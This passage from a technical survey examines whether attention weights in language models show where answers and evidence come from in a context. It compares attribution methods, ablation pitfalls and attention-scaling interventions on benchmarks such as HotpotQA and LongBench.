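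A few of the context heads focus their attention sharply on the answer in the passage. AttnAttrib, the attribution method of Basu and colleagues, uses one of these heads. For each token the model generates, the method takes the stretch of context where the head's weight is highest, then ranks these stretches by weight. AttnAttrib did better than four alternatives on NQ-Swap, Natural Questions, the simpler HotpotQA questions and Basu and colleagues' own test questions. The alternatives were: asking the model for its source along with the answer, asking afterwards, choosing the sentence most similar to the answer, and using gradients. On the HotpotQA questions, AttnAttrib's F1 was about 20% higher than that of the alternatives.

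The scores were lower when an answer depended on several facts:

| HotpotQA questions | F1, Vicuna-7B | F1, Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hop | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| 2 hops | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| 3 hops | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 4 hops | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 5 hops | 0.36 | 0.43 |

(The groups with more than two hops vary in size, so small differences between them mean little.)

Comparison questions with yes-or-no answers gave the worst result, an F1 of 0.14. The F1 rose to 0.48 when the model had to include supporting words from the context in its answer. The head attends to the words the model copies, and the model copies nothing from the context when it answers only "yes". The head is therefore much better at locating the words of an answer than at locating the evidence for it.

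### Attention to the context when the answer comes from memory

The same head also attends to the context when the model answers from memory. For example, if the paragraph contains "Located in —", a model can answer "Antarctica" while the head still puts high weight on the dash. AttnAttrib would then identify that sentence as the source, even though the sentence doesn't contain the answer.

Two interventions show how this can happen. Basu and colleagues multiplied the largest context score before the softmax by 10 in every head of the three most important context layers. The models then gave the context's token instead of the remembered answer on 92% of the questions. In another test, they left attention unchanged and cut the direct effect of the main memory-related feed-forward networks on the output. This changed 68% of the answers to the context's token. In those cases, the heads had probably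 already been passing on the context's token, but the remembered answer had outweighed it.

Suppose the heads add 3 points to the dash's score and the feed-forward networks add 5 to "Antarctica", so the model answers "Antarctica". Doubling the heads' contribution makes the dash win by 6 to 5, and removing the networks' contribution makes it win by 3 to 0. The heads' attention weights could be identical with and without the networks' contribution, although the answers differ.

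So a weight can accurately reflect what a head retrieved and still be wrong as an explanation of the answer. This experiment shows that more directly than the 2019 experiments with recurrent networks could, because the researchers had removed the answer from the text. Choosing a head for its causal role isn't enough, because a head that affects the output when the model copies from the context may not have determined this particular output.

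A dash is an unusual case because it isn't a plausible answer, so the result doesn't show how often a head attends to a plausible answer that the model doesn't return. Basu and colleagues also put the mismatch to use by adding the text that AttnAttrib had selected to the prompt, which raised accuracy on ordinary question-answering datasets by up to 9%.

Other parts of the network can help tell the two kinds of answer apart. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) trained a small classifier on the states of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They removed a name from the passage if the model already knew it from Wikipedia, which forced the model to remember it, and left the name in if the model didn't know it. The classifier distinguished the two cases with an F1 of up to 0.96, compared with 0.65 to 0.68 for classifiers that used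 only the text. But each example gave the model only one source, so the results don't establish the right label when the model knows the answer and the passage also states it, which must be common in practice.

### Attention and ablation against marked evidence

*Jevidence* (Cheng, Geuter and colleagues, 2026) compared attention with ablation on a larger scale. It used System One models, which are classifiers built from language models that give a probability for each option on a fixed list and write no text. The test had 3,279 questions from seven datasets in which people had marked the evidence. The documents had a median of 36 units, mostly sentences and table rows. The table gives the percentage of questions for which the unit a method ranked first was one that people had marked as evidence.

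| Method | Extra runs per question | Gemma, 31B | Qwen, 27B | Qwen, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| BM25 (keyword search) | 0 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 39.2 |
| Attention from the last token, heads added up | 0 | 15.6 | 23.5 | 64.9 |
| AT2 | 0 | 54.9 | 67.3 | 76.2 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 per unit | 78.4 | 80.4 | 77.1 |
| ContextCite | 128 | 86.4 | 87.1 | 81.9 |
| Jevidence | 0 | 90.3 | 85.1 | 88.8 |

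Learned coefficients improve greatly on the plain sum, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues also found. But AT2 is 6 to 32 points behind ContextCite here, whereas it roughly matched separate fits of the same kind in Cohen-Wang and colleagues' tests. One likely reason is that AT2 normally averages attention over the tokens of a written answer, but these models don't write answers, so Cheng and colleagues took AT2's attention from only the last token of the prompt.

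Their own method, Jevidence, is also a weighted sum over heads, but it includes attention from several tokens just before the last one. When they turned AT2 into Jevidence step by step, switching to those earlier tokens produced the largest gain, from 63.1% to 83.5% on average over eight models. In the 31B Gemma model, adding just three earlier tokens to the plain sum raised the result from 15.6% to 76.4% without any training. These tokens belong to the chat format and contain none of the question's words. The same change made the plain sum worse in the two Qwen models. Someone who plots attention from the token where the model produces its answer may therefore miss most of what the model located, and there is no simple rule for choosing which tokens to use instead.

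Jevidence learns its coefficients by predicting leave-one-out effects, yet it finds marked evidence more often than leave-one-out does. Cheng and colleagues found that the two methods are about equal on questions where removing a single unit changes the prediction significantly. Jevidence does better where the document repeats the evidence, where unmarked units also contain it, or where the model can answer without the document. Attention can still fall on the evidence there even though removing it changes little, much as the head that Basu and colleagues studied kept attending to the dash. This helps a system that cites supporting text, but it is a fault when the goal is to explain the model's answer, because the cited text may have made no difference.

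### Where ablation misleads

Repeated evidence distorts ablation scores for whole sentences, as it does for single words. Suppose two sentences both state the answer, and the model gives it a probability of 0.9 if at least one is present and 0.1 if neither is. Leave-one-out gives both a score of zero, because the other sentence remains when one is removed. Ablating random subsets works better, and gives each sentence a score of 0.4. The probability is always 0.9 when a given sentence is present, and averages 0.5 when it is absent because the other is there half the time. *MaxShapley* (2025) discusses Shapley values, which average a source's contribution over all possible combinations of the others and would also give 0.4 here. Approximating them takes many runs of the model.

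Masking one region is least reliable when the fact also appears elsewhere on the page. Selecting test questions by ablation can hide this problem by removing a disproportionate share of those questions. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examined 145 questions about single pages of visual documents. A benchmark's masking filter kept 68% of the questions whose fact appeared once on the page, but only 37% of those whose fact had a copy.

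An answer can also come from what the model learned in training. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, fine-tuned three models on a collection of cybersecurity texts. For each question, they supplied three relevant segments from that collection and three from texts the models had not seen. They compared how four attribution methods ranked the segments before and after fine-tuning. The similarity between the before and after rankings was 0.34 to 0.56, on a measure where random rankings of six segments would score about 0.3. When they adapted the methods to identify which segments the model already knew, accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing.

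Trinh and colleagues call such attributions unfaithful because a segment that supports the answer can get a low score. That judgement depends on the definition of faithfulness. If the model would have given the same answer without the segment, a low score correctly measures the segment's influence. But the score doesn't distinguish an irrelevant segment from one whose content the model has already learned.

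They also point out that the usual measures of attribution favour methods that resemble them. On Qwen3-8B, removing the top segment chosen by a method that approximates leave-one-out caused the largest drop on all three main datasets. ContextCite, which fits random ablations, best predicted the effects of random ablations. AT2 trains on the same kind of target, which partly explains its good results on that measure. The comparison with marked evidence avoids this circularity but does not measure influence.

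Bastings and Filippova warn that blanking out words leaves unnatural text. This applies even more to AT2, whose training hides about half of the tokens, so "Mary met John in Paris" might become "Mary John Paris". The learned coefficients also worked for whole sentences, which is reassuring because removing a sentence leaves the remaining text intact.

In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) examined a gentler test that keeps or blanks each word at random, with probabilities set by its attribution score. They found that the test favours methods with high average scores, which keep more words. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and did better on the test than attention from the last layer, which kept 17.

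Huang and Chan therefore rescaled the scores so that every method kept the same expected number of words. In the two models they tested, last-layer attention did better than random scores at choosing words to keep, averaging 0.49 and 0.46 against 0.43 and 0.37. It did no better than random scores at choosing words whose removal changes the output, with 0.77 and 0.51 against 0.78 and 0.50. Most of the methods, including those based on gradients, beat random scores only when the target was to keep more than about half of the words. Huang and Chan could not tell whether the methods had ranked the top words badly or the models needed more of the surrounding text to do the task.

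## Wrong answers despite attention to the right text

To answer one HotpotQA question, a model must name the South Australian city that includes the cricketer Walter Giffen's home suburb. One sentence in the passage says Giffen was born in Norwood, and another says Norwood is a suburb of Adelaide. A language model answered "Norwood". It may have missed the sentence about Adelaide, or found it but failed to combine it with the other one. Better search would help only with the first problem.

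Giving the model only the evidence lets researchers separate these faults without looking at attention. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) classifies failures automatically. In its controlled tests, the model Qwen2.5-14B failed to locate the evidence in 36.0% of cases when it read the full text, and in none when it received only the retrieved evidence. In another setting, full-text location failures made up only 0.5% to 1.5%, so their share depends heavily on the task.

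*MemTrace* (2026) tests systems that answer questions about long histories. Across 13 configurations, the systems failed to solve 69% to 88% of the questions whose evidence a simple search could reach. But that search was not part of the systems, so some of them may have missed the evidence.

### Comparing right and wrong answers

Attention offers a more direct check. Researchers take questions with marked evidence and record the weights just before the model writes the first word of its answer. They average the heads in each layer and compute

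relative attention = average weight per evidence token / average weight per passage token.

A value of 6 means that evidence tokens get six times the average weight. The researchers plot this value for each layer, separately for right and wrong answers. If the two curves look alike, the errors probably arise after the model has located the evidence.

An early version of this comparison instead linked wrong answers to attention on the wrong sentence. *Comparing Attention-based Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) examined models that answer questions about film plots in MovieQA. The sentence with the clue ranked highest for about 70% of all questions, but for only about 35% of those the models got wrong. However, the ranking was based partly on attention computed for the answer option the model chose, so a wrong choice could have caused the attention to the wrong sentence, rather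 than resulted from it.

The closest comparison for plain text and modern language models is in *SelfElicit* (Liu, Amjad and colleagues, 2025). In Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, the deeper layers gave much more attention to HotpotQA's evidence sentences than to the others, whether the answer was right or wrong. The paper shows this as curves, without stating the size of any gap between them. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probability that an evidence sentence received more attention than a non-evidence sentence was 59% in the first quarter of the layers, 75% in the next quarter and about 91% in the upper half.

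They then put text markers around the sentences with the most attention and told the model to read these carefully. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's share of exactly correct answers on HotpotQA from 58.9% to 68.5%, while marking the whole passage raised it only to 60.7%. For the Giffen question, the weights had located the sentence about Adelaide, which the model's first answer didn't reflect. Once the method marked that sentence, the model answered correctly.

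It is less clear how much of the gain depends on good localisation. In a separate comparison, marking sentences chosen using the upper half of the layers gave 64.9%, and choosing them using the first quarter, which barely locates evidence, still gave 61.9%.

The curves can also hide failures to find evidence. If one of two equally long, necessary sentences gets ten times the average weight and the other gets half the average, their combined relative attention is 5.25. That looks like successful localisation, although one of the necessary facts received little attention. Evidence can also have high relative attention but receive a very small share of the total. In a 10,000-token passage, 20 evidence tokens with six times the average weight get 1.2% of the attention.

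### Images and text read from images

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, made the same comparison for models that answer questions about images. They used the dataset VisualCoT, in which people had drawn boxes around the part of each image that holds the evidence. The models' deeper layers attended more to the boxed regions than to the rest of the image, even when the answer was wrong. As with plain text, the difference is shown as curves, and its size is not given as a number.

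In one example, the model invented a link between the terms "Logitech" and "nano receiver". Liu, Chen and colleagues suggest that the terms often occur together in training text and that this association outweighed the image. They draw this explanation from earlier research on language bias and don't test it.

They also darkened the regions that got little attention and had the models answer again. The share of exactly correct answers rose in all eight models, by an average of 5.7 points. But for four of the eight, they took the attention weights from a different model, Qwen2.5-VL, because of a memory problem. The largest gain, 11.1 points, was in a LLaVA model that used Qwen2.5-VL's weights, so it shows that Qwen2.5-VL had located useful regions but not that LLaVA had. The models that used their own weights gained between 4.6 and 6.5 points.

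*Magnifying What Matters* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models that read text as images, using HotpotQA passages rendered as pages of small print. In the first half of the layers, the evidence got about as much attention as the rest of the page. In the later layers it got far more, even when the answer was wrong. Attention to the evidence was only modestly higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and this gap was clearest in the two GLM models.

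They then enlarged the marked evidence to 1.5 times its original size and tested Qwen3-VL-8B on 1,000 questions.

| Answer on the plain page | Right after enlargement | Wrong after enlargement |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 26.0% | 5.5% |
| Wrong | 21.9% | 46.6% |

Enlarging the evidence raised accuracy from 31.5% to 47.9%. It corrected 32% of the wrong answers and made 17% of the right ones wrong, so about two thirds of the original errors remained. The paper describes the corrected answers as 21.9% of the wrong answers, but that figure is a share of all questions.

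Zeng and colleagues conclude that the models often locate evidence without using it. But larger letters are also easier to read, and a model might attend to the right word without being able to read it. In a related test, enlarging the words that the model itself attended to raised F1 by 6.8 points on clean pages and 17.6 on blurred ones, as one would expect if legibility is part of the problem. Models that receive plain text don't have this difficulty, so the result may not apply to them.

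Irrelevant text also lowered the model's F1, from 67.0 when the input contained only the two relevant paragraphs to 39.4 when it also contained eight irrelevant ones.

### When less attention goes with wrong answers

Competing text also explains the strongest plain-text evidence that attention and accuracy go together. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) hid statements such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in long prompts and asked for the code. The surrounding text was either neutral filler or similar statements, some of which gave the river a different code. With neutral filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B stayed at least 96% accurate up to 32,000 tokens. With similar statements, its accuracy was 11% to 21% at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

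The softmax explains why a few rivals can do more harm than a lot of filler. Suppose one evidence token with a score of 5 gets a weight of 0.75 among 1,000 filler tokens with scores of −3. Adding another 1,000 filler tokens would lower this weight to 0.60. Adding a single rival with a score of 5 instead would lower it to 0.43, and adding two would lower it to 0.30.

Liu measured attention in the eight heads that attended most to the evidence in a short prompt. Over 126,473 trials with five small models, the logarithm of the attention mass on the evidence explained 35% to 58% of the variation in the drop in the correct code's probability, compared with 2% to 8% for the logarithm of the text's length. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the probability barely dropped until the mass fell to about 0.35, and then it dropped steeply.

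But these errors differ from the Giffen one because nothing in the prompt shows which of two codes for the river is correct, so a model that returns the other code hasn't misread the text. Without such conflicts, the models were 97% to 100% accurate, and attention explained only 2% to 10% of the small losses. The study also didn't intervene on attention, so the weights might reflect the model's choice of code without causing it.

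*DySCO* shows that a model can keep ranking the right text highly while giving it less attention. It has Qwen3-8B follow a path through a long list of links. At each step, the model must find the one link that starts at the current point. As the list grew to 32,000 tokens, accuracy on a single step fell from over 90% to about 20%. At most steps, the model's retrieval heads still ranked the correct link in the top 5%, but the attention mass on it dropped sharply. The top 5% is a loose standard, since it includes 50 links in a list of 1,000. A study that reports only relative attention could conclude that the model found the evidence but didn't use it, when the model may not have singled out the right link at all.

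Attention doesn't always fall when a model fails. In tests on spoken conversations, *Why Can't They Remember?* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-Omni's attention was no more spread out when the model failed than when it succeeded on matched examples.

### More attention to a false claim

Attention to a piece of text can even be higher when the answer is wrong. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) gave ten language models prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is always yes, even if X is false. For cases where X was false, they measured the share of the last prompt token's attention that went to X, averaged over all heads and layers.

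The share was higher before wrong answers in all ten models, and the difference was significant in nine. In Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, for example, it was 7.1% before wrong answers and 3.8% before right ones. The same nine differences remained significant after adjusting for the length of the claim. This finding is about text, but the task is to confirm what a user said rather than find an answer in a passage.

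The likely reason is that the models were checking whether X is true. On false claims, answers whose written reasoning checked the facts were right 25.1% of the time, and the other answers 75.8%. For verbs such as "believe", telling the models not to check facts raised their accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 80.7%. Checking a claim would involve attending to it, so the extra attention may be a by-product of doing the wrong task.

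Nguyen and Salim tested this by lowering the attention scores from the answer's tokens to the claim's tokens in every layer. They chose the size of the reduction for each model on 50 questions and tested it on other questions. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose from 73.9% to 82.4%. When they asked the model whether each claim was true, its accuracy fell only from 80.7% to 79.6%, so the intervention hadn't simply made it answer yes more often.

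The other nine models gained at most about one point, and Llama 3.2 3B lost 2.4. Some of the larger models were already over 95% accurate and had little room to improve. Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B had room to improve and the largest relative difference in attention, but its accuracy went from 64.7% to 64.4%. In that model, attention to the claim predicts the error but probably doesn't cause it, or at least not through the direct path from claim to answer. The states of later prompt tokens may already contain the claim's content, and the intervention leaves those states unchanged.

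An AI agent can similarly attend to a stored note and be misled by it. *Mechanistic Attention Guidance for Agent Memory Refinement* (2026) calls this "attended but wrong" and distinguishes it from missing a relevant note or attending to an irrelevant one.

### Scaling up attention during the answer

If a model ranks the right text highly but gives it too little weight, raising that weight should help. *DySCO* does this for every token the model writes:

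1. The model runs up to its middle layers, and the method averages the attention weights of a few retrieval heads, chosen by QRScore.
2. It blends this average with those from earlier steps and selects the highest-scoring tokens, until they cover 95% or 97.5% of the total.
3. It adds log β to the attention scores of the selected tokens in every head of every layer, where β is greater than 1, and runs the whole model to produce the next token.

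Adding log β before the softmax multiplies a token's exponential by β. If the selected tokens have a combined weight m in some head, their new weight is

βm / (1 − m + βm).

With β = 3, a combined weight of 0.10 on the tokens that the retrieval heads selected becomes 0.25. The method therefore increases attention to these tokens in heads that had given them little.

With 128,000-token inputs, Qwen3-8B's score rose by 6.7 points on LongBench v2, a set of questions about long documents, and by 3.5 points on a test of finding one conversation among many similar ones. But it still almost always failed the path task at 32,000 tokens, where its score rose from 1% to 2%. On tasks that only require recalling something from the text, Qwen3-32B's average hardly changed, from 50.8 to 51.0.

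Two controls with Qwen3-8B help explain the gains. One let random heads select the tokens. The other selected tokens only at the start and kept raising the same ones throughout the answer.

| How the method selects tokens | Path task, 16,000 tokens | LongBench v2, 64,000 tokens | Multiple-choice questions, 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scaling | 19 | 43.4 | 61 |
| Retrieval heads, at every step | 33 | 51.2 | 66 |
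| Random heads, at every step | 20 | 47.0 | 63 |
| Selected once, at the start | 23 | 47.5 | 64 |

On the path task, most of the gain requires both the right heads and a new selection at each step, which makes sense because the relevant link keeps changing. On LongBench v2, random heads produced almost half of the gain. That test had at most 264 questions, so each score has a sampling error of at least 3 points, and the differences between the variants are uncertain.

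These results are causal evidence that the weights matter, which comparing right and wrong answers cannot provide. They don't show that too little attention causes most errors, since the model still failed two times out of three on the path task at 16,000 tokens.

### Training with the retrieval heads switched off

*From Interpretability to Performance* trains the model instead of adjusting its attention while it answers. Its method, RetMask, has a model respond to ordinary chat requests twice, once normally and once with its retrieval heads masked. Training then makes the normal response more likely relative to the masked one. The requests average 64 tokens, so training doesn't use long texts.

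Llama-3.1-8B's average score on HELMET, a collection of long-text tasks, rose from 46.40 to 48.68 at 128,000 tokens. Its score for citing sources rose from 3.09 to 5.25, and its score for ranking passages rose from 13.73 to 18.16. Simple recall was already at 95.13 and rose to 95.44. The copying score rose by an average of 0.051 in the 40 heads masked to produce the poorer responses, compared with 0.001 in the other heads.

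Part of the improvement doesn't depend on retrieval heads. When the rejected responses came from a smaller model, the HELMET score rose to 47.53, half of the full gain. Masking other heads gave 47.19. On Qwen3-8B, RetMask raised the 128,000-token average by only 0.89 points, while masking random heads raised it by 1.13. The paper attributes the weaker result to Qwen's copying, which is spread over more heads, so the remaining heads can compensate when some are masked.

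The difference between the controls and the full method suggests that retrieval heads contributed to Llama's gain. But training can also change other parts of the model, and the paper doesn't test whether masking the retrieval heads again removes the improvement. The increase in copying scores may therefore be only one of several changes behind the higher HELMET average.

### Moving attention without improving predictions

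Dangal and Shakya got their null result from a much less selective intervention, which raised attention to function words and punctuation. Their reported increase of 16% to 24% is relative to the weight these tokens already had. The average weight on such a token five positions back rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT-1.3B and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in the one-billion-parameter Llama. Each such token at that distance therefore gained, on average, about 0.002 to 0.003 of the total weight.

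That is a small change, given that the constant they added multiplies each token's exponential by 7.4. A plausible reason is that these tokens are so common that raising all of them at once makes them compete mostly with one another, so no single token can gain much.

Dangal and Shakya also tested retrieval directly by giving models four facts about people with invented names and checking whether they ranked the correct name above the other three. When the fact was 80 tokens back, OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84.0% of trials and the one-billion-parameter Llama in 58.5%. OPT's attention had also declined less at that distance, by 82% compared with Llama's 90%. The comparison therefore fits the idea that retrieval worsens as attention declines with distance, although Dangal and Shakya argue that it contradicts this idea.

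Their results within each model are better evidence for their conclusion. OPT's success rate rose from 36.0% at a distance of 10 tokens to 84.0% at 80, while its average attention to tokens at those distances fell. But the spacing between the facts also changed with distance, so distance alone may not explain the rise.

### Why the interventions disagree

The most obvious difference is that *DySCO* raises attention to tokens that retrieval heads have just selected, whereas Dangal and Shakya choose tokens by word class. The path task also suits the intervention unusually well, because the model needs one particular link at each step and can almost copy the answer from it. In belief questions, the model's main fault is answering the wrong question, and changing how much attention the claim gets may not correct that.

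*DySCO* and the suppression experiment both change attention only after the model has read the prompt. If the state at "Norwood" lacks the information about Adelaide, scaling attention can still direct the model to the sentence about Adelaide, but it cannot change the states already computed. Marking or enlarging text changes the input, so the model reads it again and computes new states. This may be why such methods can correct errors even when attention to the evidence was already high.

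None of these studies raises attention only on human-marked evidence in plain text and then compares questions where that evidence had received little attention with questions where it had received much. If a lack of attention causes the errors, accuracy should improve mainly in the first group. Similar gains in both groups, or none in either, would suggest that the errors mainly have another cause.
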